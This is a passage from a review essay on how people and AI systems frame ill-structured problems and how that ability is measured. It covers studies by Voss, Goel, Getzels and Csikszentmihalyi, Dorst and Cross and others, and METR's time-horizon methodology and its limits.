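How much of an expert's talk goes into each activity also depends on what the experimenter provides. Voss reports a separate think-aloud study in which financial analysts read company reports and decided whether to recommend an investment. Reading and checking made up 42 per cent of their statements, reasoning 24 per cent, setting goals 10 per cent and recalling information from memory only 4 per cent. Simon expected memory to supply much of a problem's structure, but these analysts had most of the material in front of them, while the experts Voss asked to imagine being minister had only a few sentences.

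### Justifying a plan that nobody can try

The specialists defended their plans by explaining how each would bring about the result, and by raising objections and trying to answer them. Voss thought this offered a way to judge solutions to ill-structured problems in general. He proposed treating the whole answer as an informal argument of the form "if X, then Y", where X is the representation and Y is the solution. The solver has to justify both. For each, a grader checks whether the reasons are acceptable, whether they support the conclusion, and whether the solver has dealt with the reasons against it.

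In the ministry problem, a well-argued case for investment could still lose marks if its author never showed that a lack of capital caused the poor harvests. This way of grading has an advantage over grading the recommendation alone, but it resembles the rubrics used for AI systems and would have some of the same weaknesses. A language model trained on many policy papers can produce a history, a cause, a plan and a reply to critics in the right order, and a grader can see that all four are there without knowing whether the history is true. Only the test of acceptable reasons would catch a false history, and it requires a grader who knows the subject.

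Voss was also clear that a sound argument can recommend something that fails. Whether a solution works, he wrote, is an empirical question.

### Whether the representation is what makes an expert

The Soviet study suggests that expertise in an ill-structured problem shows mainly in how the solver represents the problem. VanSickle notes that the novices often failed to use relevant knowledge they already had, so a shortage of facts can't fully explain how they differed from the experts. In later work on political problems, Voss and his colleagues found that more precise representations led to more specific solutions. They also studied accounts of two American crises, in which officials who shared a single view of the Korean War produced no alternatives, while those who saw the Cuban missile crisis in different ways proposed different responses. These two cases fit the pattern but prove little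 by themselves.

The chemists' results are harder to interpret. They had doctorates and years of research experience, yet they performed like the undergraduates. Perhaps they lacked the skill of structuring a political problem. Or, as Schunn and Anderson caution, they may have had the skill but lacked the knowledge of Soviet farming needed to use it, including the history of the problem. Or the political scientists may simply have described that history out of habit, because they were used to lecturing on the background to a policy.

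Accounts of the political scientists from other specialities also conflict. Voss describes their approach as very similar to that of the Soviet specialists, but less developed because they knew less. VanSickle reports that these political scientists and a group of economists were more analytical than the novices but still reasoned more like novices than like specialists. The two accounts may describe different parts of the answer, since in the table above these participants match the specialists in building a representation and the undergraduates in the length of their arguments. If so, training in a discipline teaches people to look for the underlying problem, but defending a solution to it takes detailed knowledge.

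Jan Maarten Schraagen's research on psychologists also suggests that someone can structure a problem competently and still get a poor result. Schraagen (1989), in *How do experts solve unfamiliar problems*, asked whether experts outside their own field fall back on the general methods that novices use. In a later experiment, which Schunn and Anderson describe, he told participants that the maker of Coca-Cola wanted a study of what people taste when they drink it. Like specialists in the senses, psychologists from other fields designed the study much more systematically than students did. But other specialists judged the specialists' designs to be much better than the outsiders'. The outsiders' designs were logical but would probably have failed for practical reasons.

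Schunn and Anderson ran a related test with four psychologists who studied memory, six who studied other subjects, and 30 undergraduates. Each participant designed experiments to find out why people remember things better when repetitions are spaced further apart, and a computer returned simulated results. The psychologists shared many skills that did not depend on knowing about memory, and many of the undergraduates lacked them. The task was more structured than the Soviet agriculture problem, since the researchers supplied two theories to choose between and picked a question that experiments could answer. Ten experts are also too few to show much about how common each skill is.

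### When the experts disagree

The specialists on the Soviet Union counted as experts because they had doctorates, and nobody checked whether their advice would have increased harvests. Voss acknowledged that experts on such problems may well disagree, so one cannot rely on their agreement as a substitute for a correct answer. On American trade policy towards China, for example, he noted that two specialists could hold different beliefs or give the same constraint different weight. Experts also differ considerably in how they represent a problem, and the same person may approach a problem differently on different occasions. Attitudes can affect the representation from the start. For example, a specialist who blames central planning for most Soviet troubles will probably blame it for the agricultural problem too.

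The study shows that Soviet specialists have a recognisable way of working, but not which of their conflicting representations was better, or whether the best of them was better than a student's list. Voss listed solution quality among the things researchers had not yet studied. He also remarked that people tend to rate an expert more highly when they agree with the expert.

Experts had a smaller advantage in an experiment with a measurable outcome. Franz Reither simulated a fictional North African community of 300 poor nomads who had sick cattle and little medical care. Participants managed it for twenty simulated years, and had to improve living conditions and increase the population without letting it grow too fast. The experts had spent six to eight years in a developing country, while the novices were postgraduates about to go to one. According to Voss, the experts considered more factors,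 made more decisions and increased the population more. In the last five years, though, the population fell under both groups.

Voss considered the simulation complex but relatively well structured because it had clear goals and a program that determined the effects of every decision. Its score may measure skill at controlling that program more than skill at development. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that people who consider more factors will get much better results.

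### Designers compared with puzzle solvers

All of Voss's groups worked on the same ill-structured problem, so we can't tell whether they would have thought differently about a well-structured one. In *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, Goel (1992) compared recordings of people working on both kinds of problem. He had twelve think-aloud sessions with professional designers and four with people solving puzzles, and presented detailed results for three of the design sessions and two of the puzzle sessions. He and Peter Pirolli developed the work at greater length elsewhere.

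An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed a postal machine to go in it, and an instructional designer planned a course to teach lay people a computing system. They had a one-page brief, two to three hours, and an experimenter who played the client and answered their questions. The puzzle solvers were undergraduates whom Newell and Simon had recorded years earlier. They had to replace each letter with a digit so that this sum came out right, knowing only that D is 5:

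DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

The answer is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, and anyone can check it by adding. No such check exists for a post office.

Goel divided the design transcripts into statements that lasted eight seconds on average. He coded what each statement did (such as adding or justifying an idea), what it was about and where the knowledge came from. He then grouped the statements by parts of the design and by stages of the work. He coded the puzzle transcripts with a reduced version of this scheme. Explicit deduction produced 41 per cent of the statements in the puzzles and 1.3 per cent in the design sessions. Designers mostly retrieved something from memory and modified it, or drew plausible conclusions that did not strictly follow.

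Designers also had more control over the problem than puzzle solvers did. They decided for themselves when a design was finished, based on preference, professional standards and the client's expectations. They also tried to change the client's requirements to suit solutions they already knew. An architect who persuades a client to renovate a house instead of building one is still designing, but a person who changes the rules of the letter puzzle is no longer solving it. A benchmark that forbids any change to the instructions would therefore exclude something that competent designers do. However, changing the requirements could be self-serving if the architect simply prefers renovations.

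Goel's figures on how the parts of a problem connect are less convincing. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and made about 83 of the 1,122 (34 × 33) possible links from one part to another, or 7.4 per cent. A puzzle solver with six columns made six of 30 possible links, or 20 per cent. Goel concluded that the puzzle's parts were more densely connected, because arithmetic requires a solver to attend to every carried digit while a designer can choose which connections to pursue. That explanation is plausible, but the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, so a large design will tend to have a low percentage anyway. The architect made about 2.4 links per part, and the puzzle solver made only one.

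The designers were professionals working in their own fields, while the puzzle solvers were students, so expertise may explain some of what Goel attributes to the type of problem. Giving the same people both kinds of task would be a fairer test.

Goel presented his results as evidence for a distinction that Simon had played down. They count against the idea that a design problem soon turns into a set of puzzles. The designers worked in separate stages: they structured the problem, sketched a preliminary design, refined it and filled in the details. The later stages were more constrained, but Goel thought they were still very different from puzzle solving. The puzzle sessions also had a structuring stage, but the solving that followed did not divide into stages. Puzzle solvers who abandoned a wrong path had made no progress, while designers kept and developed their early ideas.

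Simon's claim that ill-structured problems need no new basic process holds up better. Goel conceded that well-structured and ill-structured problems are hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and moves, and that the differences appear only in a more abstract description, which is compatible with Simon's claim. In the Soviet study, Voss also agreed with Simon that people turn ill-structured problems into well-structured ones, but added that this can take extensive reformulation and that a problem may change again when officials try to carry out the solution.

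### Whether one skill predicts the other

The evidence in Voss's review is mixed on whether people who are good at well-structured problems are also good at ill-structured ones. This matters for evaluating AI because most AI benchmarks consist of well-structured problems.

Some evidence suggests a shared ability. Mary Means asked schoolchildren in three year groups what they would do if their house caught fire or a bully hit them. Good answers distinguished between cases, such as putting out a wastepaper basket fire but calling the fire brigade for a bigger one. Ability mattered much more than age, which made little difference. Able eleven-year-olds did better than average or weak students six years older. Voss concluded that solving ill-structured problems is closely related to intelligence. If so, we would expect performance on these problems to correlate somewhat with scores on tests that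 have right answers, as most intelligence tests do.

Voss and another group of colleagues asked adults about car prices, the government deficit and inflation. People who had been to college gave better answers than people who had not, but taking one or two economics courses made no difference. General reasoning seems to explain the better answers, though people who go to college differ from others in many ways besides their education, and two courses don't make someone an expert.

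The chemists are the main evidence on the other side. They were presumably good at well-structured textbook problems, and as researchers they had also dealt with open questions in chemistry, yet they did no better than undergraduates on Soviet farming. Inexperience with open questions therefore can't fully explain their difficulty. Studies of Brazilian street lotteries found a similar limit within mathematics. People without schooling could do complicated calculations for the lottery, but they did worse than schooled people when its rules did not directly apply.

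Skill at solving puzzles and skill at solving a minister's problems seem to overlap in general reasoning, but to differ where a problem depends on knowing which considerations matter. Measuring the correlation between them requires giving the same people both kinds of problem and scoring each reliably. If graders disagree about which plan for Soviet agriculture is better, a low correlation would be ambiguous, because noise in the scores alone would make success at puzzles look like a poor predictor of success as a minister.

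## How problem finding and framing have been measured in people

Voss told his participants what to achieve and studied how they interpreted the problem. To measure problem finding, a researcher needs a task in which people choose what to work on. Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, psychologists at the University of Chicago, gave such a task to students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago in the 1960s.

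Getzels thought that creative scientists stood out less for solving problems than for noticing and formulating new ones. He and Csikszentmihalyi called a problem "presented" if the problem, the method and the solution are already known, and "discovered" if the solver must first identify the problem. Most tasks fall somewhere between the two. A still life could be either kind of problem, since a student might reproduce an effect learned in class or start arranging objects without a particular result in mind.

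### Art students and a table of objects

*The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints the 1971 paper that describes the method. The participants were 31 men in their third or fourth year. Each came alone to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a gear shift, a prism and a velvet hat. He arranged whichever objects he liked on a second table and drew until he thought the drawing was finished. An observer took notes and photographs. Afterwards, 23 of the men said the conditions differed little, if at all, from how they usually worked.

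The researchers took three measures before the drawing began:

- how many objects the student touched
- how unusual his chosen objects were, based on how few of the other students chose them
- how he handled them, with 1 point for just moving them, 2 for examining them closely, 3 for experimenting (such as looking through the prism), and 5 for both examining and experimenting

They combined these into a score from 1 to 4:

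problem-formulation score = 1 + number of measures on which the student was above the median

A student who touched many objects and chose unusual ones, but simply carried them across the room, would score 3.

Other measures covered the drawing stage, including how long the student kept the composition open. The researchers looked through photographs taken every six minutes for the first one that showed the drawing's final structure:

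openness = minutes until the final structure appeared ÷ total minutes

If the structure appeared after 45 minutes of a 60-minute session, the student scored 75 per cent.

Five well-known artists and critics rated each drawing for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had drawn it. Students who explored more before drawing produced work that the judges considered more original, but not better crafted. Csikszentmihalyi adds that the judges preferred drawings that had changed completely as they were made over those that were recognisable from the first strokes. In interviews, some students said they had started with an idea from art history, such as the despair in Munch's paintings. Another had picked the grapes because he used to spend summers at his uncle's vineyard in Michigan, and he chose each stroke in response to the last.

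### What the ratings can support

The judges did not agree very closely. For originality, the agreement between individual judges was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging several judges cancels some of their individual quirks, and the standard formula for *k* judges with individual agreement *r* gives:

reliability of the panel = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 5 × 0.31 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.31) = 0.69

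By the same formula, a panel would need about 20 such judges to reach 0.9. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels attributed some of the disagreement to their deliberately open instructions and some to one judge who equated originality with "honesty" and naivety.

The finding that exploration was associated with originality but not craftsmanship is also fragile. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.76, so the contrast depends on fairly small differences between ratings of 31 drawings. The panel's reliability was lower for craftsmanship, at 0.58, which would weaken any observed association between craftsmanship and exploration.

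Another weakness of the measure of unusual objects is that it partly describes the drawing, unlike the counts of touching and handling. A judge who has seen many drawings of the antique book, the most popular object, may find a drawing of the lens more original regardless of how the student chose it. And because the researchers only observed how much each student explored, they could not tell whether exploring made the drawings more original or whether imaginative students explore more.

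### The artists' later careers

The researchers traced 27 of the 31 students five years after graduation. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, they asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum holdings, and whether the former students still worked in art. The problem finders had done far better, and of the 11 students who had shown the least problem finding, eight had left art altogether.

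Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi report that success was most strongly linked to keeping the problem open for longer while drawing (*Encontrar problemas y creatividad*, 1984, a Spanish translation from their 1976 book *The Creative Vision*). This is impressive for a measure taken in one session years earlier.

Losing four of the 31 people probably would not erase a large difference, although people who had left art may have been harder to find. The small sample is a bigger limitation, because each person in a group of 11 accounts for nine percentage points. All the students had also completed at least three highly competitive years of art school, so the results may not apply to people in general.

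Careers depend on much besides problem finding. Freeman (1994) adds, in the appendix to *Finding the Muse*, that former students who were gregarious and could withstand the pressures of the art world fared better. When the researchers followed up the wider group of students after 18 years, some of the most promising were working in real estate or remodelling old houses, and one was a thriving plumbing contractor.

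The women in the wider group had outscored the men on creativity tests and received better ratings from their teachers. After 18 years, none of the women was exhibiting or known professionally, while at least half a dozen men were becoming established. The drawing experiment included only men, so it can't show whether problem finding predicted women's careers. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that creativity could not be understood by studying individuals alone, because other people decide which work counts. A later outcome can therefore reflect how people treated the artist as well as what the artist could do.

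### Whether a general test is possible

Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi doubted that anyone could build a general aptitude test for problem finding, because problem finding seems to depend on deep knowledge of a particular field. The chemists Voss studied struggled with a problem about Soviet farming, which is consistent with this.

In 1974, Patricia Arlin gave 60 people a set of objects and asked them to pose questions about the objects. Each person produced between 2 and 31 questions, and the average quality of each person's questions ranged from 1.4 to 4.7 on a six-point scale from simple to complex. Quality was related to measures of thinking and concept formation. But a complex question may not be worth answering, and counting questions would be useless for testing a language model, which can produce hundreds on request.

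Csikszentmihalyi also argued with Simon about whether machines could do this kind of work. Simon had written a program that, within minutes, rediscovered scientific results such as the elliptical paths of the planets. He took this as evidence that creativity is a form of problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi objected that Simon had given the program the relevant information and a method, turning a discovered problem into a presented one. The original scientists had to work out which information mattered. The same objection applies to any benchmark item that supplies only the relevant facts.

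### Nine designers and a litter bin

Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, asked nine experienced industrial designers to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. Each designer had two and a half hours and thought aloud while being filmed. The experimenter had prepared information sheets on single topics, such as materials or passengers' opinions, and handed one over only when the designer asked about that topic.

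All nine designers interpreted the brief differently. Some began by deciding whether to prioritize the interests of the manufacturer, the railway, the passengers or the cleaners. One designer considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether that was outside the assignment. When he learned that the toilets already emptied onto the rails, he was shocked and decided to change that too. Another expanded the job from a bin to a whole system, then cut it back as time ran short.

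Dorst and Cross described these changes with the co-evolution model, which Mary Lou Maher and colleagues had proposed. One idea, keeping newspapers separate from other litter, shows how it works:

1. The designer notices related facts in the information sheets. Newspapers make up 40 per cent of the contents of the bins, cleaners complain about collecting them, and the railway is interested in recycling.
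2. These facts suggest part of a solution, which is to keep newspapers out of the bin.
3. The designer develops the idea, perhaps as a rack beside the bin.
4. The rack changes the designer's view of the problem, which now includes collecting newspapers separately, and the designer checks whether earlier ideas still fit.

This continues until the designer's problem and solution match. Simon's architect revises the problem after remembering a fact, but here a half-developed solution can also prompt a revision.

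All nine designers had the newspaper idea, and all nine thought it was original. In an earlier study with the same brief, all 21 students had it too. Feeling a sudden insight is therefore poor evidence of originality, and a tester who saw only one answer could easily mistake a common idea for an original one. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi partly avoided this problem by checking how many students chose each object.

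To score the designs, Dorst and Cross had all nine redrawn in a similar format. Five practising designers who also taught design saw each concept for 15 seconds at a time, with a one-sentence explanation. They rated its creativity, appearance, technical quality, ergonomics and business merits from 1 to 10, then gave a separate overall mark. The judges had to rely largely on their own sense of what was creative, but earlier research had found specialists fairly consistent in judging it. Dorst and Cross reported a reliability of 0.71 for the overall mark but gave no such figure for creativity.

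Creative designs sometimes scored poorly overall. Design 8 had the second-highest creativity score, 6.8, and the lowest overall mark, 3.4. Dorst and Cross report a correlation of 0.32 between creativity and the overall mark, which rose to 0.8 without design 8. They seem to overstate that design's effect, because their published mean scores give correlations of 0.45 with it and 0.80 without it. Nine designs are also too few for a stable estimate.

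The designer who addressed the toilets received the highest creativity score, 7.6. This fits the idea that reframing helps, but Dorst and Cross did not score how much each designer reframed the brief, so they could not test that link across all nine designers.

Later research supports co-evolution as a description of design work. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found that episodes of co-evolution occurred regularly in a design team and that the team leader often started them. However, *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)* found that researchers use the term for several distinct concepts. Anyone counting these episodes in an AI agent's work would first have to define one.

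### Grading cadets on an ill-defined problem

The United States Air Force Academy wanted its graduates to be able to frame and resolve ill-defined problems, and in 1995 a group of its staff tried to grade this ability. Russell, Nici and colleagues (1996) describe the test in *Educational Outcomes Assessment*. In all, 436 final-year cadets took it in class.

Cadets had to predict how well a planned deployment would meet a commander's goal of flying 30 sorties (single flights) in three days. The plan was to send three KC-135 refuelling aircraft and 20 maintenance staff to a temporary base. The cadets had figures from three earlier deployments, which the table shows with two simple predictions worked out from each. One prediction assumes the same number of sorties per worker per day as in the earlier deployment, and the other assumes the same number per aircraft per day.

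| Earlier deployment | Sorties flown | Prediction from workers | Prediction from aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 aircraft, 30 staff, 2 days | 36 | 36 | 54 |
| 5 aircraft, 16 staff, 4 days | 40 | 37.5 | 18 |
| 1 aircraft, 5 staff, 5 days | 10 | 24 | 18 |

The predictions run from 18 to 54, so a cadet had to decide whether staff or aircraft limited the number of flights. The earlier squadrons may also have flown only as often as they needed to, so the figures may not show how many flights they could have managed. But the commander had already set the goal and the measure of success, so the cadets had less framing to do than the designers.

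After 12 minutes, cadets received a second page with questions about how confident they were, what they had assumed, what further piece of information they would want and how it would change their answer. These are good questions, but a cadet who reads them learns that assumptions and missing information matter. Grading the first page separately would have shown who noticed this without help.

Russell and colleagues defined three levels of performance by describing behaviour:

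- Excellent cadets identify the most important gaps in the problem, allow for their own biases, compare a rich variety of alternatives and have suitable confidence in the result.
- Satisfactory cadets see that the problem is ill-defined and work through it systematically, but may not reconsider their assumptions.
- Deficient cadets commit to the first apparent solution, or give up in frustration.

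They wanted to grade the process as well as the answer, partly because a student who had already read "the approved solution" might show less skill at framing. This concern is greater for language models, whose training data may include a published problem and its solution.

The graders found three levels too few, so after practising on six responses they added two intermediate grades. This made it easier to reach consensus, perhaps partly because graders torn between "satisfactory" and "excellent" could now settle on a grade in between. They then graded 108 responses, with two people marking many of them and discussing any differences. Russell and colleagues reported high consistency, and an outside consultant's ratings agreed with theirs, but they gave no figure for inter-rater agreement. Agreement after discussion also doesn't show how often the graders would have agreed independently.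 To grade all 436 responses, they brought in colleagues who had practised on a small sample.

Other sources of noise affected the cadets' performance. The staff who ran the test had no script, so the instructions varied slightly. The result did not count towards any course grade, and some cadets may have known little about aircraft maintenance. Russell and colleagues thought limited effort and knowledge had probably pushed scores below the cadets' true ability. The average score was 2.6 out of 5, and about 80 per cent of cadets showed at least some ability to frame and resolve the problem.

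Cadets' academic grades explained only 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in their scores. Russell and colleagues suggested that either the test did not measure framing or most coursework did not require it. Noise in the scores could also explain much of the weak relationship, but without a measure of agreement nobody can tell how much.

A more recent scheme assesses problem framing separately from the correctness of the outcome. Ghoreyshi and Olewnik (2025), in *An emerging assessment framework for problem-based learning environments*, developed its six themes, which include these two, from slides that 30 groups of aerospace students submitted while working on a problem. For framing, students who put the main goal in their own words rank above those who restate the problem. A tester may learn something about a second-year student from this distinction, but would learn little about current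 language models, which can paraphrase almost any goal.

### Finding problems with a language model

In *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, Sabbah and Li (2025) consider how people and models might find problems together. They reviewed earlier research, proposed a way of working and illustrated it with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, but did not run an experiment.

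In Sabbah and Li's scheme, the person and the model both look for signs of trouble. The model flags possible problems, and the person decides which are worth pursuing. The two then try different ways of framing the chosen problem, and the model simulates how customers or other people might react. Sabbah and Li expect models to help people search more widely and avoid settling for the first acceptable formulation, while people correct the models' biases and made-up information.

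Their first illustration is a fictitious software company that is losing users. The model suggested that the company's app was cluttered, impersonal and badly connected to other tools. The team first pursued the clutter and, with the model's help, reframed it as a problem of mental effort. The model then invented 30 typical users and simulated their reactions, and the team chose to work on the poor connections instead. Since the company has no real users, nobody can check whether this was the right problem.

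The other illustration comes from Dorst's account of violence in Kings Cross, a nightlife district of Sydney. The authorities had found it useful to treat the area like a music festival, which needs transport, facilities and things to do. When Sabbah and Li asked o3-mini for new ways to see the problem, its answers were "complex urban dynamics", "socio-environmental interactions" and a focus on media coverage. Its answers came close to the authorities' approach only after Sabbah and Li suggested a music festival.

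This suggests the model could develop a frame more easily than it could find one, but this is a single case with an old model. The case also uses the authorities' frame as the target, when a different frame might have worked as well. Sabbah and Li end with five propositions for others to test, one of which is that working with models will lead to more creative solutions. They say the scheme needs evidence from real organisations.

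Some of the research they review reports measured results, but for problem solving. In an experiment by Boussioux and colleagues, people working alone tended to produce more novel solutions, while people working with a model produced solutions of higher overall quality. This result may not carry over to problem finding, because the participants already had a problem to solve.

### Process, product and later outcome

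| Study | Process | Product | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art students | Scored from observed behaviour | Scored by five judges | Careers, after 5 and 18 years |
| Industrial designers | Described but not scored | Scored by five judges | Not studied |
| Air Force cadets | Graded from written answers | Prediction not checked against a real deployment | Not studied |
| Sabbah and Li's illustrations | Described but not scored | Not scored | Not studied |

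The art study provides the strongest evidence because it compared all three, but its measures of process would be hard to reuse with AI. A student who spends half an hour handling objects gives up time and has little reason to pretend, while a language model that has learned what graders like can write several paragraphs that look like exploration using very little compute. A rubric based on the cadets' levels would have the same weakness, because a model can list assumptions and alternatives that have no effect on its answer.

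Scoring only the product avoids rewarding that kind of display, but it can miss good framing. A designer might find a better problem than anyone else and then run out of time to solve it. Later outcomes are harder to fake, but they take years to appear and depend on dealers, employers and luck.

None of these studies assigned some people to explore the problem for longer and others to start work immediately, so none can show that framing caused better results. That experiment would be easier with a language model than with art students. A tester could run the same model many times on the same brief, require it to consider other versions of the problem in half of the runs, and ask judges to rate the results without knowing which runs included that step.

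## METR's time horizons and its tests of judgement

Many people follow AI progress through a single chart, which shows how long a task AI agents can complete and how fast that length is growing. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the chart in March 2025 and published a major update in November 2026. Each task behind the chart has a stated goal and a program that checks the result. For the update, METR also gave models some tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these than on coding.

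### How METR computes a time horizon

Benchmark percentages are hard to compare across years, because a test that stretches a new model usually gives an old one a score of zero. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, therefore measured each task by the time a person needs for it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
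2. An AI agent attempts the same task several times (about eight in the original study), and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product, so if three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, it is 60 minutes. The ordinary average is 70 minutes, because the slowest time pulls it up. METR had no usable human times for 21 of the original tasks, so its researchers estimated the times.

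The curve has this form:

chance of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* marks the 50 per cent point.

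Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes out of 20 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 60 minutes | 10 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 120 minutes | 5 | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 240 minutes | 2 | 10% | 1 to 9 |

Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by three, so a logistic curve fits these results exactly. With logarithms to base 2, *β* is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The agent's time horizon is 60 minutes. For higher reliability, one can use the task length at which the curve crosses 80 per cent, here about 25 minutes.

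METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Length is therefore only part of what makes a task hard for a model. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

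Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates, and found that horizons had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models then available, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 per cent success and about 15 minutes at 80 per cent.

The trend is much more certain than any single horizon. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed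 human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

Doubling a time horizon may also take more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve. Difficulty for models hardly rose as tasks lengthened from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

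### What a task needs before it can have a length

The original suite had 170 tasks. One was a three-second multiple-choice question about which of four files was a shell script (a file of commands). A nine-minute task was to find and fix a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run up to 30 times faster. By January 2026, METR (2026) had expanded the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more.

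METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. In the original study, it also had someone complete every task at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. These rules allow a fair comparison between people and agents, and they come close to Simon's requirements for a well-structured problem.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that automatic scoring restricts the form of answers, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and less reliant on value judgements. One of their tasks, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to infer conversion rules from example files and use them to convert data from one format to another. Although the agent has to work out the rules, a program can still compare its output with the right answer. If the task were to decide which format a company should adopt, the program would have no right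 answer to use for comparison.

The need for a human time also filters out some tasks, because METR can only time people who can finish a task and know that they have finished. Rittel and Webber's planners have no such finishing point, so timing them would measure their budget more than the problem's difficulty. Seven of METR's original tasks, in machine-learning research, posed a similar difficulty because people could always improve their results a little further. METR gave those tasks a length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. This worked because each task had a numerical score. A council could spend eight hours on a high-street plan, but METR would have no score from which to set a pass mark.

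The tasks also leave out most of the background that experienced workers rely on. When METR timed outside contractors on five problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Voss's specialists owed much of their advantage to knowing the history of Soviet farming, and that kind of knowledge would help little on METR's tasks.

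Kwa gives another reason why tasks like these may overstate models' abilities. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and receives a score for its performance. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for this training. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability, METR would have to make them more realistic than the ones companies train on, which Kwa thinks is hard.

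### Messy tasks and code that maintainers would reject

In 2025, METR ran two checks on how much the tidiness of its tasks mattered. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones it tested, so the failure rates are out of date, but the methods are still instructive.

For the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues scored each of the longer tasks for "messiness", giving it one point for each of 16 factors it had. The factors included whether the situation was novel, whether the environment changed on its own, whether a resource could run out and whether the work needed real-time coordination.

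The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. They then compared each task's messiness with the gap between its actual success rate and the rate predicted from its length. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a drop in success of roughly 8.1 per cent, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that gap. If this trend continued, a task with 12 points would have a success rate about 70 per cent lower than an average task of the same length, but no task in the suite was messy enough to test that.

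Models were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success had risen by about 40 percentage points in both groups since the start of 2023. This is decent evidence that moderate messiness lowers success without slowing progress. It is weaker evidence about framing, because several of the messiness factors have nothing to do with it. A resource shortage, for example, makes a task harder without making the goal less clear.

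The other check compared automatic scores with a reviewer's opinion of the same work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks that had taken the maintainers of two large open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38 per cent of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without changes, although four had passed every test.

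All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had other problems such as faulty formatting. METR estimated that each would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job. METR called these estimates very rough. The two projects also have unusually high standards.

METR repeated the exercise with newer agents and the projects' real maintainers. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, four developers reviewed 296 contributions. They saw only code that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, and anything else counted as a failure (METR, 2026). METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed. The share of passing code that reviewers would accept thus rose from none in four to about half, which suggests that agents improved, although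 the projects and the reviewers were different. Many rejections were for code that did not fix the fault, which better tests might have caught.

These failures show that a scorer can check much less than the job requires. But the tasks were only underspecified, since the maintainers knew what they wanted and nobody disputed the goals.

### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026 the best models were completing so much of the suite that it needed longer tasks, and METR warned against relying on any horizon above 16 hours. METR (2026) had already found that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. When it corrected one modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

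Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure had been about an hour. On coding and on optimisation, where the aim is to maximise or minimise some measure, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

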